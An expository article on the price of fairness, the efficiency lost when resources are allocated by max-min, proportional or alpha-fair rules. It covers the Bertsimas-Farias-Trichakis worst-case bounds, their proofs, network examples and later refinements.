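# The price of fairness in resource allocation: how the cost of egalitarian solutions changes with the number of players and jobs

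## What the price of fairness measures

The price of fairness is the share of total benefit lost by dividing resources according to a fairness rule instead of maximizing the total. When people are assigned work rather than given goods, it is the extra cost of a fair assignment over the one with the lowest total cost. The division with the largest total can leave some people with next to nothing, and giving those people more usually reduces the total. Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists use the price of fairness to measure this reduction, which depends on the fairness rule, the problem, and the number of players and jobs.

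Two groups independently introduced the measure around 2009. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, studied the division of goods and chores, while Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, studied resource allocation in general, motivated by air traffic. When bad weather disrupts flights, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to draw up a new schedule that divides the delays among airlines. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published scheduling methods that they expected to cut this cost dramatically, but most were never used. Bertsimas and colleagues attributed this to fairness, because the cheapest schedule for the industry as a whole can leave a particular airline worse off than before.

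### Players, utilities and the largest total

In this kind of allocation problem, a central decision maker divides resources among n players and knows what each of them wants. Each allocation gives player i a utility uᵢ, a non-negative number that measures how much the player gets out of it, such as a transmission rate, a sum of money or years of life. Judging an allocation requires only the list of utilities (u₁, …, uₙ), so the theory mostly uses the utility set U instead of the resources. U contains every combination of utilities that the players can have at the same time. Much of the general theory assumes that U is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable combinations is also achievable. Allowing lotteries between allocations is one way to make U convex, if the utilities then stand for expected utilities.

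The utilitarian optimum is the allocation with the largest sum of utilities:

maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ over all u in U.

The allocation with the largest total utility need not be unfair. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two players who share two resources, with one unit of each available. Each player's utility is the square root of the total amount they receive. The utility set is a quarter of a disc, made up of all non-negative pairs (u₁, u₂) with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 2. The largest sum is 2, at (1, 1), where the players have equal utility. Because the players are alike and have diminishing returns, an extra bit of resource adds most to the total when it goes to whoever has least.

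Fairness and total utility conflict when the players differ and their returns do not diminish. Suppose that players A and B share one unit of a divisible resource, and that the whole unit would give A 3 units of utility but B only 1. If A receives a share x, the utilities are 3x and 1 − x. The largest possible total is 3, which requires giving A everything.

### Rules for a fair split

Max-min fairness, the egalitarian rule, makes the worst-off player as well off as possible:

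maximise min(u₁, …, uₙ) over all u in U.

For A and B, this means equal utilities. A receives a quarter of the resource and B three quarters, so each has a utility of 0.75 and the total is 1.5.

With more players, looking only at the worst-off can leave resources idle. Suppose two players share one unit of a resource, each gaining utility 1 per unit, and a third has a resource worth 1 that nobody else can use. The worst-off player can never have more than 0.5. The allocations (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) both reach that level, but the second gives the third player more without taking anything from the other two. The lexicographic form of the rule breaks the tie by maximising the lowest utility, then the second lowest without lowering the first, and so on. Formally, it sorts each allocation's utilities in increasing order, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and prefers the allocation with the larger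 number at the first position where the sorted lists differ. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) call this rule leximin in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*. The refinement affects the price of fairness because here it raises total utility from 1.5 to 2, the highest possible.

Equal utilities can look odd when players differ a great deal in what they could achieve. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, point out the drawback: the rule may inflict a large loss on others to lift a player who could not have gained much even when acting alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for two-player bargaining in 1975, answers this by comparing each player with that player's own best case. Write Mᵢ for the maximum achievable utility of player i, the most that player could get if the allocation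 served nobody else. The rule is then

maximise min(u₁/M₁, …, uₙ/Mₙ) over all u in U.

A's maximum utility is 3 and B's is 1, so each gets half the resource and half of their maximum. Their utilities are 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2.

Proportional fairness, which extends John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 to any number of players, works with percentage changes. An allocation u* is proportionally fair if a move to any other allocation u brings percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less:

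(u₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + (uₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ* ≤ 0 for all u in U.

The even split between A and B is proportionally fair. Moving a tenth of the resource from B to A raises A's utility from 1.5 to 1.8, a gain of 20%, and lowers B's from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of 20%. The equal-utility split is not proportionally fair, because the same transfer would give A 40% more while B would lose only about 13%. When U is convex, the proportionally fair allocation maximises the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. When U is not convex, a proportionally fair allocation may not exist. For example, if two players compete for a single indivisible item and there are no lotteries, every allocation leaves at least one player with zero utility, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

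Kalai-Smorodinsky and proportional fairness agree about A and B, but they rest on different principles. For two players, both avoid waste, treat the players symmetrically and do not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility. Nash's solution is the only rule that meets these three conditions and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same when options the rule did not pick are removed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that meets the three conditions and monotonicity, so no rule meets all five. Monotonicity requires that player 2 not end up with less when player 1's maximum utility stays the same and, for every utility player 1 might demand, player 2 can have at least as much as before.

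Max-min fairness on raw utilities depends on the units. Recording B's utility in tenths, so that B gets 10 per unit, raises A's share of the resource from a quarter to ten thirteenths. Because of this, papers use the name "max-min fairness" for different rules. Nicosia and colleagues apply it to raw utilities and treat Kalai-Smorodinsky as a separate rule. Bertsimas and colleagues first divide each player's utility by that player's maximum and then run the lexicographic procedure, so for two players their max-min fairness is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

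### A loss, a ratio or a rise in cost

Once the decision maker has picked a rule, the price of fairness compares two totals. Let S be the total at the utilitarian optimum and F the total under the fair rule. Bertsimas and colleagues define the price as a relative loss,

p = (S − F)/S,

which always lies between 0 and 1. For A and B it is (3 − 1.5)/3, or 50%, under equal raw utilities, and (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, under equal fractions of each maximum. Caragiannis and colleagues use the ratio r = S/F instead. It starts at 1, when fairness costs nothing, and has no upper limit. The two forms carry the same information:

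r = 1/(1 − p) and p = 1 − 1/r.

A loss of 50% is equivalent to a ratio of 2, a loss of 90% to a ratio of 10, and a loss of 99% to a ratio of 100. The choice of form changes how growth looks. When the ratio rises in proportion to the number of players, the loss flattens out just below 100%.

For jobs and chores, the totals are costs, and the fair total is the larger one. The price is the relative increase, (fair cost − cheapest cost)/cheapest cost, which can exceed 1. If the cheapest assignment costs 10 and the fair one 35, the increase is 250%. Caragiannis and colleagues invert their ratio for chores, dividing the fair cost by the cheapest, which gives one plus the increase. A ratio of 2 therefore means losing half the benefit for goods and doubling the cost for chores.

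*Fair task allocation in transportation* (Ye, Zhang and Dekker, 2015) gives a small example. Port terminals have five jobs to assign to three trucking companies, and each company has quoted a price for the jobs it can fit into its timetable. The cheapest assignment costs 95 and leaves one company without a job. Ye and colleagues do not know the companies' utilities and expect the companies to be unwilling to reveal them, so they apply max-min fairness to the number of jobs each company receives. The most even distribution the timetables allow gives two companies one job each and the third company three. The cheapest assignment with that distribution costs 105, so the price of fairness is 10/95, or 10.5%.

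Another assignment with the same spread costs 125, and if the terminals had to use it, the price would be 31.6%. So when several allocations count as fair, the price depends on which one is used. Caragiannis and colleagues use the most efficient one because they want to know how much efficiency a fair allocation can keep. Bei and colleagues add a strong price of fairness, which is based on the least efficient one. This measure suits a participant who knows that the procedure will produce a fair allocation but can't choose which one.

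The price of anarchy also compares an outcome with the best total, but it measures the loss caused by players who pursue their own interests and may not reveal their true utilities. The price of fairness measures the loss when a decision maker who knows the utilities and controls the allocation deliberately gives up part of the total for fairness.

### Scaling and the mix of players

In the earlier example, the even split between A and B loses a third of the total utility. Dividing A's utility by 3 gives both players a maximum of 1, which researchers call normalisation. The even split then gives each player 0.5, for a total of 1, and every other split that uses up the resource also totals 1. The loss is now zero, although each player receives as much of the resource as before. Changing the units doesn't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky or proportionally fair allocations, but it changes the price,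 because the price depends on a sum across players.

Whether 33% or zero is the better answer depends on what the 3 and the 1 stand for. In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) accept normalisation where a utility function only represents a player's preferences among the options, because multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change those preferences. (Even then, the normalised total is a convention that counts everyone's best case as equally good.) They reject normalisation where the numbers measure something meaningful in itself, such as life-years, minutes of delay or money. Their main example is kidney transplants. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. If A and B were two groups of patients who gained 3 life-years and 1 life-year per kidney, an even split would give up a third of the achievable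 life-years, and normalising would hide that loss.

Adding players can also raise or lower the loss, depending on how much they get per unit. If A gets 3 per unit and the other n − 1 players each get 1 per unit, like B, equalizing raw utilities loses a share 2(n − 1)/(3n − 2) of the best total, and equalizing fractions loses 2(n − 1)/(3n). If B is instead the only player who gets 1 per unit and the rest get 3, like A, equalizing raw utilities loses 2/(n + 2).

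| Players | Newcomers like B, equal raw utilities | Newcomers like B, equal fractions | Newcomers like A, equal raw utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 44.4% | 40% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 53.3% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 64.3% | 60% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 66.4% | 66% | 2% |
| Limit | two thirds | two thirds | 0 |

If the newcomers are like B, the loss rises but never exceeds two thirds, because the best total is 3 and any split that uses up the resource produces at least 1, since every player gets at least 1 per unit. If they are like A, the loss falls towards zero as B's share of the resource shrinks. With normalisation, the loss is zero in every row, whichever type of player joins.

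Large losses can also occur with only two players. Suppose A gets 99 per unit of the resource and B gets 1. Equal raw utilities lose 98% of the best total, because B needs almost the entire resource to keep level with A. Equal fractions lose just under half. As A's utility per unit increases, the first loss approaches 100%, while the second stays below 50%. Under equal raw utilities, the number of players alone therefore can't guarantee a limit below 100%, and finding one requires restricting the differences in scale.

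### One problem, the worst problem and the average problem

Each percentage above describes a single problem. Nicosia and colleagues instead define the price of fairness as the supremum of the loss over all problems of a given type, which is the smallest number that the loss never exceeds. A worst-case bound is any limit that holds for every problem in a stated class, and it is tight if some problem in the class attains it. The class with one player like A and four like B contains only one problem, so that problem's loss of 61.5% under equal raw utilities is the tight bound. Wider classes can include problems with larger losses. Among convex problems with normalised utilities, the worst-case loss rises towards 1 as the number of players grows, even though sharing one resource as A and B do causes no loss on that scale, however many players there are.

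To define an average, we must specify how often each problem in the class occurs, as well as the class itself. Ye and colleagues generate 100 random problems for each of their scenarios and report average cost increases, while other researchers choose a probability distribution and calculate the average from it. Losses and ratios can be converted into each other for a single problem or a worst case, but not for averages. For example, two problems with losses of 0 and 90% have an average loss of 45%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8, but their ratios are 1 and 10, which average 5.5.

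The average loss can also fall as the worst-case loss rises. Suppose that, with n players, a fraction 1/n of the problems lose a share 1 − 1/n of the total and the rest lose nothing. As the number of players goes from 2 to 10 to 100, the worst-case loss rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, while the average loss falls from 25% to 9% to about 1%.

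## The first general bound, 2011: the worst-case loss grows with the number of players

Engineers were measuring the efficiency lost to fairness in communication networks years before anyone proved a general limit on it. The players in these studies are flows, which are streams of data from a sender to a receiver, and the resource is the capacity of the links between them. A flow's utility is usually its transmission rate. The sum of utilities is then the total traffic the network carries, and the price of fairness is the share of that traffic lost when capacity is allocated fairly.

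### Network studies and cases with no loss

Most early work was numerical and dealt with particular networks. In 2001, for example, Bonald and Massoulié derived results for proportional fairness on a few network layouts but needed simulation to assess max-min fairness, as Bertsimas and colleagues note in their review of the field.

Max-min fairness did especially badly in wireless networks. In *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks* (2004), Radunović and Le Boudec proved that when battery life does not limit transmission, max-min fairness gives every flow in a wireless network the same rate. All the senders interfere with one another, so any flow can give up a little of its rate to speed up any other. Max-min fairness therefore moves capacity to the slowest flow until all rates are equal, and one nearly disconnected device can slow the whole network to its own speed. Similarly,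 in Wi-Fi networks of the time, if one device was so far from the base station that it could send only 1 megabit per second, devices that could send 11 also slowed to about 1. In simulations of six flows among 12 devices scattered over a 100-metre square, proportional fairness carried up to ten times as much traffic as max-min fairness when the transmitters were powerful.

Simple wired networks allow exact answers. Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, gives the rates for a row of L links with a capacity of 1 each. Every link carries one short flow that uses only that link, and a single long flow uses all L links. The long flow's rate is

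1/(L^(1/α) + 1),

where the number α sets the fairness rule. Values close to 0 maximise total traffic, α = 1 is proportional fairness, and max-min fairness is the limit as α grows. Each short flow gets whatever the long flow leaves on its link.

With ten links, the largest possible total is 10, which requires giving the long flow nothing. Max-min fairness gives the long flow half of every link, for a total of 5.5 and a loss of 45%. Proportional fairness gives it one eleventh of every link, for a total of about 9.2 and a loss of 8%. As more links and short flows are added, the max-min loss rises towards 50% and the proportional loss approaches zero.

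Examples like this led to the conjecture that a fairer rule always carries less traffic. Wang, working with Ao Tang and Steven Low, disproved it with a network of five links in a row, two with a capacity of 10 followed by three with a capacity of 1,000. Each link has its own short flow, one longer flow crosses links 1 and 2, and another crosses links 2 to 5. Max-min fairness, the fairer rule, carries a total of about 3,006.7 and proportional fairness about 3,006.3, against a maximum of 3,020. Switching from proportional to max-min fairness speeds up the long flow on links 1 and 2 and slows down the one on links 2 to 5, which frees capacity on all three large links at once. The gain is tiny, and Wang did not know whether other networks could produce a bigger one. The related article *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* gives an exact condition for when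 fairness and throughput conflict.

Researchers also knew of problems where a fair solution loses no efficiency. Butler and Williams (2002), in *Fairness versus efficiency in charging for the use of common facilities*, studied how a large university might split the cost of central computing facilities among its faculties. They used a linear program to find the cheapest way to provide the facilities. The solution to the program's dual, a companion linear program, describes how to charge the users efficiently. The dual can have several optimal solutions, and Butler and Williams showed that one of them is also fair by the standards of cooperative game theory.

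Around 2009, Chakrabarty and colleagues identified a class of problems with no loss, in which the utility set is a polymatroid. A polymatroid caps the total utility of every group of players. Adding a player never lowers a group's cap, and it raises a large group's cap by no more than it raises the cap of a smaller group inside it. Suppose two players can each have at most 1 and can have at most 1.5 together. The allocations (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1) all add up to 1.5. In any polymatroid, all allocations that waste nothing have the same total, so every fairness rule that avoids waste reaches the largest total.

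Wang's row of links is not a polymatroid. If the long flow has a rate of 1, no other flow can speed up without slowing it down, yet the total rate is 1 instead of L. Bertsimas and colleagues considered the polymatroid condition too narrow to cover many practical problems and looked for a bound that would hold without it.

### A limit that depends only on the number of players

Their theorem has two conditions. The utility set must be convex and compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary, and all players must have the same maximum achievable utility, greater than zero. With n players, the price of fairness p then satisfies

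p ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness,

p ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

The first limit can also be written as ((n − 1)/(n + 1))². Because all players have the same maximum utility, the max-min rule gives the same result whether it compares raw utilities or fractions of that maximum.

Convexity is a mild condition when the resources are divisible. It holds, for instance, if any mixture of two feasible divisions is also feasible, the decision maker may leave resources unused, and each player's utility depends only on their own share, with constant or diminishing returns. Mixing two divisions then gives each player at least the corresponding average of their two utilities, and the decision maker can discard any surplus.

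A weaker limit is easy to derive. With every player's maximum set to 1, averaging the n allocations that each serve a single player gives everyone 1/n, so the max-min total is at least 1. The best total is at most n, so the loss cannot exceed 1 − 1/n. The table compares this limit with those of Bertsimas and colleagues.

| Players | Simple limit | Max-min loss | Max-min ratio | Proportional loss |
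|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11.1% | 1.13 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 1.33 | 17.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 36.0% | 1.56 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 44.4% | 1.80 | 30.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 66.9% | 3.03 | 46.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 96.1% | 25.5 | 81.0% |

The improvement is greatest for small groups. For two players, the worst-case loss under max-min fairness is about 11%, less than a quarter of the bound from the simple argument. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a decision maker with only a few players can be fair without giving up much of the total. As the number of players grows, the worst-case loss approaches 100% under both rules, though more slowly under proportional fairness.

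The max-min limit is tight for every n. Cao and colleagues point out that the proportional limit was proved tight only when the number of players is a perfect square, such as 4 or 100. Later work sharpened the proportional limit and dealt more fully with players whose maxima differ.

The wireless simulations show that the theorem's limit depends on players having equal maximum utilities. For six players, the theorem limits the max-min loss to 51%. If proportional fairness carried ten times as much traffic as max-min fairness, max-min fairness carried at most a tenth of the largest possible total, a loss of at least 90%. The simulated utility sets were convex, but the players' maxima were unequal because a sender close to its receiver could reach a far higher rate than a distant one. Those losses come largely from differences in scale, as when one player gets 99 units of utility from a resource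 and another gets 1 unit from the same resource. The theorem removes such differences by requiring equal maxima, and it limits the loss that remains.

### Why the max-min loss cannot be larger

The proof takes the highest utility level that all players can reach at the same time and compares it with the largest total utility that convexity permits given that level. It scales the utilities so that every player's maximum is 1, and it assumes that the decision maker can always throw utility away. This assumption adds only wasteful allocations, which neither the fair rule nor the utilitarian rule would select.

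**The equal-utility point.** Let t be the highest level that every player can reach at the same time, so that (t, …, t) is in the utility set U and no higher equal point is. The average of the n allocations that each serve one player gives everyone 1/n, so t is between 1/n and 1. Max-min fairness gives every player at least t, and the fair total F therefore satisfies

F ≥ nt.

**The supporting hyperplane.** The equal-utility point is on the boundary of U. Through any boundary point of a convex set, it is possible to draw a flat surface, a supporting hyperplane, that leaves the whole set on one side. With two players, this is a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. In algebraic terms, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy

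w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ t for all u in U.

The weights work like prices. Giving player i a unit of utility costs wᵢ, and the total budget is t.

Each weight wᵢ is between 0 and t. If wᵢ were negative, the decision maker could start from the equal-utility point and discard some of player i's utility, which would push the weighted sum above its limit, t. Nor can wᵢ exceed t, because U contains the allocation that gives player i a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, and the weighted sum for that allocation is wᵢ.

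**The knapsack bound.** Every allocation in U stays within this budget and gives each player at most 1. Finding the largest total under these two conditions alone is a fractional knapsack problem. It is like the problem of a shopper who has a budget of t and can buy n items, or fractions of them, at prices w₁ to wₙ. Each item is worth 1, so the shopper does best by buying the cheapest first.

All n items together would cost 1. The shopper can spend only t, so the goods left in the shop cost at least 1 − t. As no item costs more than t, those goods amount to at least (1 − t)/t items. The best total S therefore satisfies

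S ≤ n − (1 − t)/t = n + 1 − 1/t.

**The last minimisation.** Combining the two inequalities gives

F/S ≥ nt/(n + 1 − 1/t) = nt²/((n + 1)t − 1).

The last step is to find the value of t that minimizes the right-hand side. If t is close to 1, everyone can do well together and fairness loses little. If t is close to 1/n, the fair total may be low, but the budget is also so small that the best total cannot be much larger. The worst value is between these two, and setting the derivative to zero gives t = 2/(n + 1), where the right-hand side equals 4n/(n + 1)². The loss is 1 − F/S, so it is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². For five players, the worst level is t = 1/3, with a fair total of 5/3 and a best total of 3.

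The proof for proportional fairness is similar, but the weights come directly from the definition of the rule. If player i receives utility uᵢ* under the fair allocation, the condition on percentage gains and losses means that the weighted sum of utilities, with weights wᵢ = 1/(nuᵢ*), is at most 1 for every feasible allocation. As before, no weight can exceed 1, so every player receives at least 1/n.

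Let y be the number of items that the shopper can buy, counting fractions. Those items cost at most 1 altogether, and the players they represent receive at least y²/n in total under the fair rule. (The minimum occurs when the items all have the same price, 1/y.) The other n − y players receive at least 1/n each. Dividing the sum by y, which is at least as large as S, gives

F/S ≥ y/n + 1/y − 1/n.

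The right-hand side is smallest when y = √n, which gives the limit in the theorem. So in the worst case for proportional fairness, the utilitarian optimum serves about √n players, compared with about half of the players in the worst case for max-min fairness.

### A row of links that reaches the limit

Bertsimas and colleagues use a network much like Wang's, but with more long flows, to show that the max-min limit is tight. The network has k links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Each link carries one short flow, and k − 1 long flows use all the links, so there are n = 2k − 1 players. Any flow could reach a rate of 1 if it were alone in the network, so the players' maxima are equal.

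With three links, there are three short flows and two long ones. The largest total rate is 3, reached when each short flow gets 1 and the long flows get nothing. Max-min fairness divides each link equally among its short flow and the two long ones, so all five flows get 1/3 and the total is 5/3. The loss is (3 − 5/3)/3 = 4/9, or 44.4%, which is exactly the limit for five players.

This loss occurs because each long flow needs capacity on all three links, so each unit of long traffic displaces three units of short traffic. Max-min fairness gives the two long flows a total of 2/3, which reduces short traffic by 2 units, for a net loss of 4/3. The prices in the proof also differ by a factor of three, with 1/9 for a short flow and 1/3 for a long one. Proportional fairness partly accounts for this difference. On the same network, it gives each short flow a rate of 3/5 and each long flow 1/5, for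 a total of 2.2 and a loss of 26.7%.

How much max-min fairness loses here depends on the mix of flows as well as on their number. With k links and m long flows, every flow gets a rate of 1/(m + 1), and the loss is

m(k − 1)/(k(m + 1)).

The loss is greatest when short and long flows are about equally common. With five flows, the loss is 37.5% if four are short and one is long, 44.4% if three are short and two are long, and 37.5% if two are short and three are long. A single long flow can take at most half of each link under max-min fairness, so the loss in Wang's example never exceeds 50%. If nearly all the flows are long, there is little short traffic to displace.

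This mix also explains how fast the worst case grows. With k links and k − 1 long flows, the best total is k, but the max-min total is (2k − 1)/k, which is always below 2. A network with 100 links and 199 flows could carry 100 units of traffic, and max-min fairness would carry 1.99. In ratio form, the limit for n players is

(n + 1)²/(4n) = n/4 + 1/2 + 1/(4n),

so for large n the best total can be about n/4 times the fair one. Doubling the number of players roughly doubles this worst-case ratio. For proportional fairness, the ratio is n/(2√n − 1), or about √n/2, and it takes four times as many players to double it. Bertsimas and colleagues reach the proportional limit by adding more long flows, k² − k instead of k − 1. With three links, this makes nine flows. Each short flow gets 1/3 and each long flow 1/9, and the total is again 5/3 out of a possible 3.

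The row of links covers only odd numbers of players. For even numbers, Bertsimas and colleagues use a utility set that describes a single resource. Half of the players need 1/n of the resource to reach their maximum utility of 1, and the other half need all of it. With two players, A needs half a unit and B needs a whole unit. The highest total utility is 1.5, reached when each gets half a unit, so that A has a utility of 1 and B has 0.5. Max-min fairness moves a sixth of a unit from A to B, which gives both a utility of 2/3. The total falls to 4/3, a loss of one ninth, or 11.1%. Proportional fairness loses nothing in this case, because the even split already has the largest product of utilities.

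Bertsimas and colleagues stress that their network examples are not pathological, and a row of links is a standard model in network research. But reaching the limit requires more unusual traffic, in which almost half of the flows cross every link and each of the others uses a link that no other short flow uses. A real network with 199 flows may look nothing like this, so the 98% limit is a poor guide to how much of the total would be lost to fairness there. The comparison between the two rules has a similar weakness. The theorem shows that the worst case is milder under proportional fairness, but proportional fairness can still give the smaller total in a given problem, as it does in Wang's five-link network, where the maxima are unequal.

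A decision maker can avoid the largest losses by accepting an allocation that is only approximately fair. When U is convex, the average of the utilitarian, max-min and proportional solutions achieves at least a third of the best possible value on each criterion. On the network with three links and five flows, the average gives each short flow about 0.64 and each long flow about 0.18. The total is about 2.29, a loss of 24% instead of the 44% under the max-min solution, but the long flows get little more than half of their max-min rate. Bertsimas and colleagues object to such compromises because the average can waste resources and because no set of principles singles it out in the way that the bargaining axioms single out the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. It is therefore hard to tell which properties of a fair allocation the average keeps.

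### Without convexity, two players are enough

The theorem fails if the utility set is not convex. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two players and only three options. Giving everything to one player yields utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and splitting the resources leaves each player with a small utility ε. Max-min fairness requires the split, because it is the only option that leaves neither player with zero, so the total falls from 1 to 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the loss is 98% of the largest total, and it approaches 100% as ε shrinks.

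No option meets the definition of proportional fairness, and choosing the one with the largest product of utilities instead gives the split again.

Two nearby radio transmitters can present a choice like this. If both send at full power, they interfere so badly that hardly any data gets through, but either could send at full speed if the other were silent. Indivisible items create similar gaps in the utility set, and researchers have developed separate bounds for such items.

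Randomising between the options makes the set convex again. If a coin toss decides who gets everything, each player has an expected utility of 1/2 and the expected total is 1, so fairness does not reduce the total in this example. Lotteries extend the theorem to any finite list of options in which the players have equal maximum utilities. For two players, the max-min loss in expected total is then at most 11.1%, however badly they would fare under a direct split.

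The coin toss is fair only beforehand, since one player still ends up with nothing. If the same choice comes up many times, the players can take turns instead. Radunović and Le Boudec build this into their model of wireless networks, which divides time into slots and measures each flow's average rate over many of them. Two transmitters that would interfere with each other can alternate slots, so each averages half its full rate.

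## Milder fairness and unequal players: how the bound was refined, 2012 to 2025

The number α in Wang's formula for a row of links sets the fairness rule, from the utilitarian optimum to max-min fairness. The 2011 theorem gives the worst-case loss for two of these rules, proportional and max-min fairness. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended it to every other value of α, so a decision maker who finds the loss under max-min fairness too large can check how large it might be under a milder rule.

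### Between the largest total and the worst-off player

For any α except 1, an α-fair allocation solves

maximise (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/(1 − α) over all u in U.

At α = 1, the rule instead maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which is equivalent to maximising their product. The economist Anthony Atkinson studied this family of rules in 1970 as a way to express aversion to inequality, building on earlier work on risk aversion.

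A small gain counts for more when it goes to a player with less utility. If one player has half as much utility as another, a small gain for the poorer player counts 2^α times as much as an equal gain for the richer one. The two gains count equally at α = 0, while the poorer player's gain counts twice as much at α = 1 and 32 times as much at α = 5. As α grows, the worst-off player comes to outweigh everyone else.

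In the opening example, players A and B get 3 units and 1 unit of utility from the same resource. For α above zero, A ends up with 3^(1/α) times B's utility.

| α | A's utility | B's utility | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 42.3% |
| Limit for large α | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |

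The allocation depends on the units of utility except at α = 1. For large α, the rule equalises raw utilities, unlike the max-min rule in the 2011 theorem. This difference disappears when all players have the same maximum utility, as the main theorem of 2012 again assumes.

### The worst case for each α

For a convex and compact utility set and equal maxima, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the price of fairness p satisfies

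p ≤ 1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x],

where the minimum is over all x from 1 to n.

The fraction describes a row of x links with x short flows and n − x long ones. Each long flow uses all x links, so α-fairness gives it x^(−1/α) times the rate of a short one. Dividing the total rate by x, the largest possible total, gives the fraction in the formula. Minimising over x therefore finds the mix of short and long flows for which α-fairness loses the largest share of the possible total.

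On the row with three links and five flows, for example, the loss is 12.1% at α = 0.5, 26.7% under proportional fairness, and 35.7% at α = 2.

The formula reproduces both of the 2011 limits. At α = 1, the fraction simplifies to x/n + 1/x − 1/n, the expression in the 2011 proof, which is smallest at x = √n. As α grows, x^(1+1/α) approaches x and the fraction approaches n/(x(n + 1 − x)). This is smallest at x = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

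| Players | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 62.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 96.1% |

A milder fairness rule slows the growth of the worst-case loss, but the loss still approaches 100% as the number of players grows. For a fixed α and many players, the bound on the loss is 1 − Θ(n^(−α/(α+1))), so the share of the total left in the worst case shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). Doubling the worst-case ratio of the best total to the fair total takes about four times as many players at α = 1, eight times as many at α = 0.5, and 2,000 times as many at α = 0.1.

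The best x is often not a whole number, and then no row of links reaches the limit exactly. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed shared single-resource problems that come close. Over a range of values for n and α, the loss in these problems fell short of the limit by 0.5 percentage points on average and by 2.3 at most.

### Why two players lose at most 6.7%

The gap matters most for two players under proportional fairness. The formula then uses x = √2, about 1.41, and gives a limit of 8.6%, but the loss is never that large when the two players have equal maxima. Cao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the tight limit is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%.

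They traced the difference to a step in the 2011 proof, in which a shopper with a fixed budget buys players' utility at prices set by the fair allocation. With two players, the shopper buys all of A's utility and 41% of B's. To make the fair total as small as possible, the proof in effect gives B two prices, 0.71 for the part the shopper buys and 1 for the rest, although a real player has only one price.

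With a single price for B, the worst case is a problem in which A needs √3 − 1, or about 73%, of a resource to reach a utility of 1, and B needs all of it to do the same. The utilitarian optimum gives A that 73% and B the rest, for a total utility of 1.268. Proportional fairness splits the resource in half, which gives A 0.683 and B 0.5, for a total of 1.183, or 6.7% less than the optimum.

For three or more players, the tight limit of Cao and colleagues is equivalent to the formula for α = 1 with x restricted to whole numbers, so a row of links always attains it. The limit falls from 17.9% to 16.7% for three players and from 35.0% to 33.3% for six. It stays the same when n is a perfect square, because √n is already a whole number. The relative improvement peaks when n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12. It is 22% for two players but only about 5% for six,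 so the correction matters little for larger groups.

### What the worst-off player gives up

Lowering α preserves more of the total utility but leaves the worst-off player with less. Bertsimas and colleagues measure that player's loss by the price of efficiency, the percentage by which the lowest utility falls short of its level under max-min fairness.

Suppose three players each need a quarter of a resource to reach a utility of 1, while a fourth needs all of it. Proportional fairness gives everyone a quarter of the resource, so the first three reach 1 and the fourth gets 0.25. Max-min fairness would give everyone a utility of 4/7, or about 0.57. The price of efficiency is the drop in the lowest utility from 0.57 to 0.25, which is 56%, the highest possible for four players with equal maxima at α = 1. The price of fairness under proportional fairness is zero here, because no other allocation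 has a larger total utility. Max-min fairness would lose 30% of that total.

The limit on the price of efficiency also rises with the number of players, but it falls as α increases. For four players, it is 32% at α = 2 and 21% at α = 3. For a large number of players n, it is 1 − Θ(n^(−1/α)), so a larger α protects the worst-off player better as the group grows.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to choose α from these limits. One is to balance them, which for four players means an α of about 2, where the limits are 30% and 32%. The other is to set a ceiling on one of the losses. For a manager with four players who accepts losing up to 20% of the total, they recommend an α of about 1 in one passage and about 0.5 in another. Their formula limits this loss to 25% at α = 1 and to 20% at about α = 0.6. They also advise against values above 2 for four players, since moving from 2 to full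 max-min fairness adds only six percentage points to the worst-case loss of the total.

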